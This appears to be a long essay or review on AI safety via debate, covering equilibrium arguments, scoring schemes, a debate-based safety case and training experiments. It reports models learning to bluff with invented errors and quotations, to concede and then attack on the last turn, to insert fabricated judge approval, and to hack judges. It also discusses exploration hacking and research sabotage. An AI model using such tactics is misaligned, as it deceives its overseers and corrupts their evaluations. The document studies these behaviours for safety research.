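Models can also be clumsy when asked to mislead. Kenton and colleagues ran versions of their experiments in which the prompt told Alice to give a wrong answer. At first she jumped to conclusions that her own working didn't support, and she sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, which suggests that this was the easier way to win. By contrast, when Bob's prompt told him to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, he was at first vague and pedantic, but later in training he made up arithmetic errors, and the weakened judge believed him. These findings are descriptions of transcripts and don't measure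 how much more persuasive his false critiques became.

A direct test would compare the model before and after debate training. Experimenters would prompt the earlier version as well as they could to defend false answers, let it pick the best of, say, sixteen attempts, and record how often it convinced people not involved in training. They would then give the debate-trained version the same false answers and number of attempts, and add some tasks that aren't debates, such as writing a cover story for a mistake. The reply would be right if the two versions did about equally well, but if the trained version did much better, debate would have added a skill that prompting doesn't supply.

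The test should also include a third model, one rewarded for convincing the same judge with no opponent present. Developers who decide against debate will probably train their models this way instead. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice like this, she learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. Debate training could therefore make a model better at misleading people than it was before, but less skilled at it than the model developers would otherwise have trained.

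## Whether the best strategy in debate is to be honest

The objection assumes that a debater can gain by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would prevent this. If one debater lies, the other can win by exposing the lie, so each does better with an answer the other can't refute. The true answer should be the hardest to refute. If Irving and colleagues are right, a model that learns to win debates also learns to tell the truth.

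### Why the truth should win

In the original game, each debater picks its own answer. Suppose the judge tosses a coin when both give the same answer, and picks the true answer with probability w when one is true and the other false. If both debaters tell the truth, each wins half the time. A debater who switches to a false answer wins with probability 1 − w, so if w is 0.8, lying cuts its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2. Telling the truth is therefore an honest equilibrium, in which both players are honest and neither could gain by lying. Giving the same false answer isn't stable, because either debater could raise its chance from 0.5 to 0.8 by switching to the truth. If w were below one half, each debater would have a better chance of winning by lying.

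So the reply depends on w being above one half on questions the judge couldn't answer alone. Irving and colleagues argue that it can be, because a debate only has to settle one small point. If a claim rests on two further claims, each of those on two more, and so on through twenty levels, there are about a million claims at the bottom. A debate reaches only one of them, because at each level the opponent attacks the claim that seems weaker. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares this to the board game Go. One game follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible moves, but it still gives evidence about who is stronger, because good players foresee where the other paths would have led.

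Irving and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the claim that honesty is the best strategy in debate. If the debaters never make a mistake, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time.

In practice, debaters make mistakes and judges can't always follow the arguments. A reader's comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, explains what the argument that honesty is the best strategy requires. It must be possible to break any question with a correct answer into smaller questions, so that a person can check the smallest answers directly and check each larger answer by taking the smaller ones as given. The debaters must also be able to find this breakdown. The judge must be able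 to follow the decisive step once the debaters reach it, but doesn't need to be good at spotting lies in general.

Occasional random errors by the judge shouldn't matter much, since they average out over many debates. Buhl and colleagues worry more about systematic errors, such as favouring claims that appeal to a human bias. On questions where judges reliably prefer the false claim, w is below one half and the best strategy is judge hacking. Some true answers may also lack a step-by-step argument. An experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising because she has seen many like it fail, but still lose a debate to someone with a neat argument in its favour.

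### The debater who was dealt the wrong answer

Suppose all of these assumptions hold, but the protocol assigns the sides. If w is 0.8, the debater defending the true answer wins 80% of the time and its opponent wins 20%. Defending the true answer would be the better strategy for the opponent too, but it can't switch sides, so it can only try to win more than 20% of the time with the false answer.

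Even if the judge were perfect, the theory wouldn't predict how the debater with the false answer would argue, because it would get zero whether it conceded, argued candidly or invented quotations. With an imperfect judge, it gains from any tactic that persuades the judge. In both cases, theorists can prove that the true answer wins without proving anything about how the losing side argues.

The same holds for a critic who must attack every answer. The reply gives Alice, the proposer, a reason to offer correct solutions, since they are the hardest to attack. But when she does, Bob, the critic, still gets more reward for bluffing than for conceding, as long as a bluff sometimes works. In self-play, Alice and Bob share weights, so the best overall policy is to argue as well as possible for whichever side it holds, true or false. The reply is therefore a good answer to the worry that Alice's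 solutions will be wrong, but it doesn't address the worry about what the network learns while playing Bob.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a way to measure how strongly a protocol favours the truth. They run it twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and record how far the judge believes the model each time. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. In their example, the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6:

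ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) ≈ 0.29

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. They do when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater we are scoring.

| Illustrative case | Belief in truthful model | Belief in lying model | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model argues alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
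| Two identical models debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| Judge believes whatever it hears | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row shows why they don't just measure the judge's accuracy. Current models usually pick the true answer when they are free to choose, so a judge who believed everything would usually be right. But a model would lose nothing by lying to that judge.

They tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and several stronger models arguing, some of which had a calculator. They used a squared-error version of the score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, while consultancy, in which the judge questions a lone model, scored 0.28 to 0.37. But a judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, so debate added less than 0.2. The experimenters prompted the models to argue each side and didn't train them, so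 the scores reflect the incentive at the start of training, which may change as training continues.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also model how an agent that could choose its side would respond to the incentive. If D is the agent score difference, the agent argues for the true answer with probability

e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β))

where β is a constant that is larger for agents less sensitive to reward. With β at 1, a difference of 1.39 makes the agent argue for the truth 80% of the time, and a difference of 0.29 makes it do so 57% of the time. When the protocol assigns sides at random, the probability is one half whatever D is. A large difference then means that the false side usually loses, and the model still spends half its training defending it.

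### Paying a debater to concede

One could instead change the scoring so that a debater with nothing true to say does best by conceding, as Demski proposed. In this scheme, one player makes a proposal, and the two players then take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops, which it may do at random after any turn. After each turn, a human judge considers whether the new argument defeats the previous one, assuming that the new argument will not itself be defeated. If it seems to, the player who made it scores +1 and the opponent scores −2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. The scores add up over the debate.

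In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gets 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI then points out that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second AI concedes. Both finish on −1. If the second AI had conceded instead of objecting, both would have finished on 0.

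Suppose the judge accepts an attack with probability a, and then accepts the opponent's refutation of it with probability b. If we ignore later turns, attacking scores a − 2b on average and conceding scores 0, so a player should attack only if its attack is more than twice as likely to succeed as the opponent's refutation.

| Attack | a | b | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objection to a false answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
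| False objection to a true answer | 0.4 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| False objection, weak judge | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| True objection, weak judge | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

When the judge is competent, the scheme rewards Bob for catching a real error and makes him concede when there is none, but a weak judge can cause it to reward false objections and deter true ones. Demski thinks a general guarantee would require the easiest lie to be at least twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. Lying being harder than telling the truth on average wouldn't be enough, because some lies are easier than others.

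The penalty is 2 rather than 1 because a player might get the last word. Suppose a lie is sure to convince the judge, and the opponent is sure to refute it if given another turn. If there is a 10% chance that the debate ends first, the liar gains an average of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points with a penalty of 1, but averages 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points with a penalty of 2. However, the larger penalty means the game is no longer zero-sum.

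Unlike a fine for every rejected objection, this scheme charges Bob nothing for an unconvincing objection unless the opponent goes on to refute it.

Demski gives another reason to want both players honest. Suppose developers had a tool that could look inside a network and detect when it was lying, or working out how to sway the judge instead of thinking about the question. They would want to penalise this during training. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, he argues, they couldn't do so safely, because the first player is meant to give the best answer and the second to find a plausible lie. A penalty for lying might therefore stop training from making progress. His own scheme avoids this conflict because a player with no honest objection can concede. The conflict is sharpest when the protocol assigns sides, since a debater that has to defend a false answer and is penalised for every lie may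 learn to say very little.

Vojtech Kovarik argued that debate must stay zero-sum. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Raising the flaw would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will raise it if confusion counts as a draw, but not if confusion counts as a loss for both players. Kovarik feared that any departure from a zero-sum game would give debaters some reason to go easy on each other.

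Demski accepts that this is a problem for his scheme if players aren't already honest. If a player can always find something that fools the judge, each can gain a point by making the other lose two, much as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player unsure of its opponent might then give up early to limit its losses, even when it has a true objection. Honest players also concede early, so the developers couldn't tell from short debates whether players were being honest or limiting their losses. Short debates would also give the models little practice at refuting dishonest objections.

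Demski added a note to the essay after discussing it with a commenter, Rohin, and called part of his own analysis "pretty weird". He had wanted to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever, but no scoring rule will help if that player can always find another convincing reply, because a human judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Rohin thought one has to assume that convincing dishonest replies sometimes run out. Demski preferred to assume only that they are harder to find during training, but conceded that he hadn't given much of an argument for scoring that isn't zero-sum. His point about penalising lies doesn't depend on the analysis he withdrew.

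### Errors that neither debater can find

An honest debater can also lose when it knows that its opponent is wrong but can't show where. Buhl and colleagues call an argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation. Researchers discovered the problem in experiments with human debaters.

For example, a fast test can show that a very large number isn't prime even if nobody can find its factors. A debater who wants to claim that it is prime could pick some value X and say that the number has no prime factor up to X and none above X except itself. At least one of these statements is false, but an opponent can't always tell which. If they could, they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and we have supposed that nobody can do this.

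A flaw can be hard to find in a long argument even without any special mathematics. Suppose Alice's case for a false answer has 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. If Bob has to pick one step to challenge, he finds the error 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge sees him challenge a correct step, which is also what the judge would see if Alice's argument were sound and Bob were bluffing.

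Alice can do this without lying. She can think each step is 99% likely to be true and still know that the conclusion is false. The conclusion, which the protocol may have assigned to her, is then the only thing she asserts that she believes to be false. But she is still trying to deceive the judge, and a detector that checked whether she disbelieved each step would miss this.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate so that debaters would not gain from such arguments. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a prover, Alice, who breaks her claim into smaller claims, and an estimator, Bob, who says how probable he thinks each one is. Alice then picks the claim she thinks he is most wrong about and breaks that down, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to check. If Bob's estimates are accurate, Alice should lose reward on average when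 she argues for something false.

In the 100-step argument, Bob can now give every step a probability of 0.99 instead of having to find the bad one. That is the right estimate for someone who knows that one step is wrong but not which. Alice earns reward by showing that his estimates are wrong, but she doesn't know which step is bad either. If she picks a good one, his estimate is off by only 0.01.

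The example also shows that a tiny change in the estimates can reverse the answer. If all 100 steps were certain, the conclusion would be certain. If each had a probability of 0.99 and they were independent, the conclusion would have a probability of about 0.37. The theory has to assume that answers don't change in this way, an assumption called stability. Buhl and colleagues say that when this assumption fails, the protocol returns no answer, which wouldn't mislead users but might happen often. They were unsure how to show that stability holds for the questions they cared about.

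Guan and Hou tried to train models this way on QuALITY, the reading questions used in earlier debate experiments. Their prover, Alice, and their estimator, Bob, both started from a Llama model with one billion parameters but had separate weights. More capable models checked the final claims by majority vote. Guan and Hou trained Bob to reduce his Brier score, the squared difference between his estimate and the truth. On a false claim, an estimate of 0.9 scored 0.81 and an estimate of 0.5 scored 0.25. They rewarded Alice for exposing Bob's errors and for reaching correct final answers. Bob got no reward for attacking a true claim, so this version had no critic rewarded for arguing for a falsehood. Alice could still start from a wrong answer, because her opening claim could be drawn from the multiple-choice options.

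The training barely worked. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the starting model was almost flat. Larger versions, with three and eight billion parameters, did little better, and the largest took four days to run 120 rounds. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob rated nearly everything close to 0.5 even though he could read the passage.

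In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that agents converged on strategies "that exploit estimator weaknesses" or on uninformative ones. The detailed results support the second description much better, since a prover that hardly changes hasn't learned to exploit those weaknesses. They also call the failure structural and not merely a matter of scale. But their main runs lasted at most 100 rounds and updated Alice only every fifth round, or about 20 times, and they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They kept the debates shallow and didn't test whether Alice could hide flaws. The trial does show that an incentive built into a game may never affect the models' weights if they can't play well enough to learn from it, but it gives very little evidence about what a competent prover would learn.

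### From correct answers to an honest model

Buhl and colleagues built prover-estimator debate into a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent to do AI research in an offline datacentre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains it through debate, and goes on debating its answers and actions and retraining it while it works. The case rests on four claims:

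1. Training has brought the model close to the best strategy for the whole debate game.
2. A model playing that strategy makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the fraction of mistakes below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. A model with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Because of the fourth claim, the argument can hold even if the agent is sometimes dishonest. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and ε is 1%, so it takes about ten bad actions. If sabotaging a paper took fifty bad actions, the company would probably be safe even if the agent chose its ten to be as harmful as possible. Buhl and colleagues assume the remaining errors are that harmful. Their argument fails if one or two bad actions could do great damage, or if the agent can coordinate its errors across runs.

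The first claim has a large gap. A model might deliberately avoid trying an argument that would win, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out. UK AISI posted a version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to an online forum, where one reader objected that a complete solution would require getting the model to reveal any knowledge that people could verify. He thought this might be nearly as hard as the problem debate was meant to help solve.

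The definition of honesty matters as much to the question of deception as the four claims do. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. By that definition, Mary's true but misleading reply about Valentino is honest and a sincere mistake is not. They acknowledge that debating whether a research paper contains untrue claims might not catch a paper that is accurate but subtly misleading, and they expect that debating each step of the agent's work would help only somewhat.

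Buhl and colleagues also don't claim that debate training would make a model value honesty, although one footnote seems to. In both the paper and the forum version, it says that their argument "does guarantee" robustness to new conditions or "internalisation of certain values". This is almost certainly a misprint for "does not guarantee". The same sentence allows for some misaligned outputs, and the footnote later says that stronger techniques "might" provide guarantees of robustness, which would be odd if the argument already provided them. A misprint would also fit the design of their case, in which they keep training the model during deployment because it might otherwise stop playing honestly, or might have been faking good behaviour all along.

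Another reader of the forum version doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on explaining subtle truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. One of the paper's authors replied that they were also unsure and wanted to see what happened in experiments. The author thought honesty had a better chance in a debate that repeatedly breaks claims down, because a debater can lose on one inconsistency and can't bury it among many other claims.

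Julian Michael, who ran the debate experiments with human experts, doubts that debate would be enough for alignment even if it fully succeeded. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) rejects the argument that truthfulness would solve alignment because one could ask a truthful model what it ought to do. Debate at best gives a model accurate feedback on questions where people can agree on standards of evidence, and what a particular user wants isn't one of those questions. A user may ask for something other than what they meant, and the judge has no access to what they meant. Users may also be wrong about what they want, or want it because someone manipulated them, so the ideal feedback would come from a wiser version of the user, who doesn't exist.

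After the talk, an audience member asked whether rewarding good debaters also rewards manipulation. Michael called this a common worry and said that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point it out. He added that judges could refuse to accept arguments from debaters who weren't clearly acting in good faith, with the opponent helping to enforce the rules. This would discourage manipulation that an opponent can recognise and explain. When a debate-trained model answers a user directly, no opponent is there to point out manipulation unless the developer keeps running debates on its answers, as Buhl and colleagues propose.

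## What models learned when they were trained to win debates

The language models of 2023 and 2024 often defended false answers badly unless somebody coached them. Khan and colleagues prompted models to debate and found that many admitted or hinted that their assigned answer was wrong. In a 2024 course project that used abstract algebra questions, GPT-4 also revealed by default that it was defending a wrong answer, even when the prompt told it to stick to that answer.

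A chain of four prompts almost eliminated this. The first asked GPT-4 to answer the question as well as it could. The second gave it the wrong answer and asked what mistakes could have led there. The third asked it to pick one mistake and describe it in detail, and the fourth asked for a full wrong solution, written as a confident student would write it. So GPT-4 could already write a plausible false argument, but did so more easily when it treated the falsehood as someone else's mistake. The project didn't establish whether these arguments would fool anyone, because its judge, GPT-3.5, was too erratic. In one test, replacing "think about" with "think thoroughly through" in the prompt cut the judge's successes from seven in eight to two in eight.

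Reinforcement learning replaces this kind of coaching with reward. Sometimes the experimenters set out to produce false answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and others at OpenAI trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that a smaller verifier model would accept. In debate training, by contrast, models argue for false answers because every debate needs two sides.

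### Debaters with assigned answers

Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2, which was Anthropic's main model at the time, on the QuALITY reading questions. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and became incoherent over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The judge was prompted to trust only quotations that software had verified.

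The judge learned at the same time, from the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 other questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

We can't attribute this improvement to the debaters, because the judge was changing too. For any one version of the judge, stronger debaters didn't clearly produce more accurate verdicts. The difference in strength between the two debaters mattered much more, and the judge did considerably worse when the better debater argued for the false answer. Winning debates was therefore partly a skill that worked for either side. Radhakrishnan also read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought that the debater was learning to find the best evidence for whichever answer it argued for.

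The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies, partly because the ordinary version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. Their debater, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, learned from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then trained on debates against itself. By the end, it beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the starting version. Training didn't reward the debaters for making the judge accurate, so learning to win must have helped the true side more than the false one. The false side still won about 23% of debates across the versions tested.

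One transcript shows how a trained debater can mislead with genuine quotations. The debate is about why a family in a story about space travel is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets. It claims that the story explicitly describes a missionary endeavour, and quotes a character who looks forward to having lots of babies. The other debater says the family wants to make money. It claims that the story explicitly gives this as the motive, and quotes a grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. Neither quotation says why the family is travelling. The second debater later quotes the grandfather grumbling about his vehicle and presents this as dissatisfaction with an investment. Software can confirm that the quoted words are in the story, but it can't check whether they support the debater's claim.

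An opponent is supposed to point out such things. To see how much having an opponent helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three ways of presenting arguments from consultants, who never see an opponent's case.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, read separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
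| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. The judge was only 2 points more accurate with debates than when reading two consultants side by side, and some of that difference may be due to the debaters' different training. In a further test, the judge was just as accurate when debates ended before either debater could reply. It seems to have weighed the evidence on each side without relying much on rebuttals, so a debater who stretched a quotation probably lost little when its opponent objected.

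### A critic that agreed first and attacked last

A critic in the proposer-and-critic design can concede, an honest option that a debater assigned a side lacks. Kenton and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wells and others (2026) in which the critic learned not to concede.

Wells and others trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, to debate the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was either the same Qwen model that the debaters started from or a weaker one, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. In the short version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again.

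The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, it rose more than in training without a critic but less than in training on the correct answers. In the longer game, however, the weaker judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 steps, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language as incomplete or not good enough to count as a proof. It had also learned to say in its first critique that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. These tactics took longer to appear with the Qwen judge.

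A critic that regularly makes both claims about the same solution is unlikely to be reporting its opinion both times. This pattern is therefore better evidence of insincerity than a single bad objection, which might be an honest mistake. It could still come from habit rather than planning.

The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. This can happen if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts only 20% of correct solutions but 5% of incorrect ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they are still four times as likely to be accepted as incorrect ones, so training favours correct answers. A proposer can therefore learn to solve problems from debates that mislead the judge, which makes the proposer's accuracy a poor guide to how honest the debates are.

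For this comparison, Wells and others reported one run of each set-up, using a single random seed, though they say their other experiments were consistent with the results. They had also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why Wells and others limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). The accuracy gains are therefore weak evidence for debate. The finding about the critic's behaviour is easier to trust, because that behaviour follows from rewarding the critic only for rejections and giving it the last word.

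### A stronger model on harder problems

The DeepMind experiments used a more capable model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started with a slightly lower score but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the run.

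At its peak, the debate-trained model solved 74.7% of problems it hadn't trained on. The peak was 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when correct answers supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They had four debate runs, three runs without an opponent, and one run with correct answers.

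The change in accuracy after the peak matters more than the 2 points, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and would often train past it. After the peak, accuracy fell without an opponent while the reward kept rising, but it stayed close to its peak with debate.

The judge's verdicts followed the same pattern. Counting correct verdicts would have hidden some of this, because a judge that accepts nearly everything can still score well. Suppose Alice, the proposer, solves 75 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of her correct solutions and 20 of her 25 wrong ones. It has given 75 correct verdicts while catching only five errors. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. For this judge it is

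(70 × 5 − 20 × 5) / √(90 × 75 × 25 × 10) ≈ 0.19

The numerator is the product of the two kinds of correct verdict minus the product of the two kinds of mistake. The numbers under the root count the solutions that the judge accepted, the solutions it rejected, the right solutions and the wrong ones. The coefficient declined steadily during training without an opponent, but held up for much longer with debate.

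#### What Bob wrote instead of conceding

By late in training, Bob, the critic, rarely conceded under either of his prompts. Two transcripts from the second half of training show what he wrote instead. In the first, Alice has to find the smallest value of an expression, and she evaluates it at a point that no three positive numbers can reach. Bob points this out, and the judge rules against her. In the second, Alice has to find the values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. She correctly answers 64 and 1/4, and explains why 1 doesn't work. It gives the terms 0, 1 and 2/3, which aren't a geometric sequence. Bob claims that she contradicts herself by ruling out 1, but the judge rejects his objection.

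In both transcripts, Bob announces a "single, outcome-changing error". The phrase comes from his instructions, which in both cases were to name such an error only if Alice was wrong. If these transcripts are typical, he learned to announce real and imaginary errors in the same way, so the judge could no longer use the announcement to tell whether Alice was wrong.

Kenton and colleagues call the second critique a bluff, but the published transcript leaves out Bob's private reasoning, so he may just have been confused. Another run gives some reason to suspect he wasn't. When the experimenters rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, he learned to tell right ones from wrong ones reasonably well. This doesn't prove that he could do so while they were rewarding him for attacking her.

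The judge's instructions also warned that Bob is "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". When Bob had the honest-broker prompt, this was wrong about his instructions but fairly described what his reward had taught him to do. The warning gave the judge reason to discount Bob's opinion of a solution, but not his quotations from it.

#### Limits on the critic

Despite the warning, Bob won almost every debate in preliminary runs without a word limit, because his critiques grew much longer and the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless experimenters restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept Bob from dominating, although at 150 he became more aggressive and occasionally still did. The limits also stopped him from explaining subtle errors properly. The experimenters therefore relied partly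 on a word limit to do what Irving and colleagues had hoped the opposing debater would do.

The weakened judge, which couldn't reason privately and often accepted Bob's invented quotations, was considerably more reliable when Alice had a rebuttal. It was less reliable with only Bob's critique and least reliable with no critic at all. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been in the shorter game under the stronger judge.

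Some bluffs in these debates contained no false statement. In one, Bob asks the judge to "carefully examine" a piece of Alice's calculus, especially how she works out where a function rises and falls. Her calculus is correct, and he never says otherwise. Alice replies that he "misrepresents my argument" and that his critique is baseless, and the judge agrees with her. A count of false statements would miss Bob's request, as it would miss Mary's answer about Valentino.

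#### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also ran versions in which they prompted a player to deceive. They told Alice to solve the problem privately and then hide a subtle mistake that changed the answer. Early on, she did this badly. In one transcript, she has to find the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different when rounded down. She reports that her method has found no solution, but still answers 1024. The judge almost accepts this, claiming to recognise a competition problem with that answer, but then works out that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2.

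Alice's accuracy started much lower in these runs than in the ordinary ones, but as she learned to ignore the instruction, it recovered to a similar peak in debate. Bob's reward gave him no reason to be honest, and he kept inventing errors when arguing before the weakened judge.

Taken with the honest-broker prompt, these runs suggest that the reward mattered more than the instructions. Bob learned to disregard an instruction to be honest, and Alice learned to disregard an instruction to deceive. That is reassuring when a prompt asks for deception that isn't rewarded, but not when it asks for honesty that isn't rewarded. Alice also learned to ignore the instruction without an opponent, so the effect isn't specific to debate. With the weakened judge, this took her about a fifth of the training, and then she began to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misbehaviour a relatively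 mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not lose the tendency so easily.

### What models learned without an opponent

Defenders of debate can fairly object to considering Bob alone, because developers who reject debate would probably train a single model to satisfy the judge instead.

This training taught Alice to write comments in the voices of the judge and of Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions included such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. As she did this, the judge's written evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

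In one example, a boss leaves nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and Alice has to count the possible typing orders after lunch. She assumes that letter 9 is always typed first in the afternoon and gets 128. But letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or might arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which gives 704 orders. Alice includes a made-up review in which "Bob can't find flaws" and the judge follows every step, then repeats that she needs to be rewarded, and the judge accepts her answer.

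Alice's text is manipulative, but it is less clear that she is deceiving anyone about the answer. She writes that she is confident and right, and she may well believe the answer is 128. She also says she wants a reward in text that the judge can read, which a careful deceiver would avoid. The invented review is more deceptive, because it presents approval that nobody gave.

When Alice had an opponent, her late solutions didn't show the same hacking, though she still used shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Arnesen and colleagues found a similar contrast between two models that each had to argue for assigned answers.

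| Effect of training | Debater | Consultant, trained with no opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% |
| Accuracy of the judge | Up 4 points | No clear change |
| Correlation between win rates with the training judge and with another judge | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The fall in the consultant's quotations was barely significant because the numbers varied so much. The consultant also became more repetitive, and by the end, 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

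For the last row, the experimenters showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The relative performance of different versions of the debater was almost the same with GPT-4o as with the training judge. The results for consultants matched much less closely, so consultants had probably learned some tricks that worked specifically on the training judge.

Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters learn more generally useful or informative ways of arguing. It also supports the conclusion that debate training makes models better at misleading, since the skill isn't tied to one judge. But each debater in this test argued both sides of every question, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the transferable skill lay in defending false answers. A result with GPT-4o also doesn't show that the skill would work on people.

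Skill at hacking a judge also carries over easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their runs with a fifth of the training problems. Models rewarded for correct answers did much better on the problems they had trained on than on new ones, but the gap was smaller for models rewarded by the judge. The researchers attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. A model might therefore learn to hack a judge from relatively few problems and then do it on many others. However, the new problems were still mathematics, and the judge was the same.

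Other ways of making the judge harder to fool didn't work as well as debate. Letting the judge choose between two solutions made the hacking faster, and having Alice set out her solution in numbered steps lowered her accuracy. Preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than runs with no critic, which suggests that developers have to train the critic to get the benefits of debate. But when Gould and others (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs, optimising the critic added little.

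### Whether catching errors reduces deception overall

Defenders can use these results to argue that debate reduces deception overall. A model trained without a critic is rewarded for wrong answers that the judge misses, and it learns whatever made the judge accept them. Adding a critic means fewer of these answers succeed. Developers would keep Alice's solutions and discard Bob's attacks, so Alice's habits matter most, and they were better after debate.

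The evidence for this is fairly good in the case of Alice's solutions. At their peaks, the debate-trained model gave about 253 wrong answers per 1,000 problems and the model trained alone gave 274, and the difference grew as training continued. More importantly, the debate-trained model didn't fill its solutions with made-up approval from the judge.

But wrong answers aren't necessarily deceptive, and counting them leaves out everything the model practised as Bob. Whenever Bob attacks, exactly one player is defending a false conclusion: Bob if Alice is right, and Alice if she is wrong. Once Bob has stopped conceding, about half of the attempts used for training therefore defend something false, however accurate Alice becomes. A model trained alone to 73% accuracy defends something false in only 27% of its attempts. Both models may be sincerely mistaken in many of these cases, and many of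 Bob's attacks earn no reward. Still, debate can reduce Alice's false answers while giving the network more practice at arguing against the truth.

The balance between these two effects depends partly on the judge. The weakened judge rewarded many of Bob's made-up claims, while the stronger one usually rejected his nitpicking. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no clear answer, and debate is meant for such questions.

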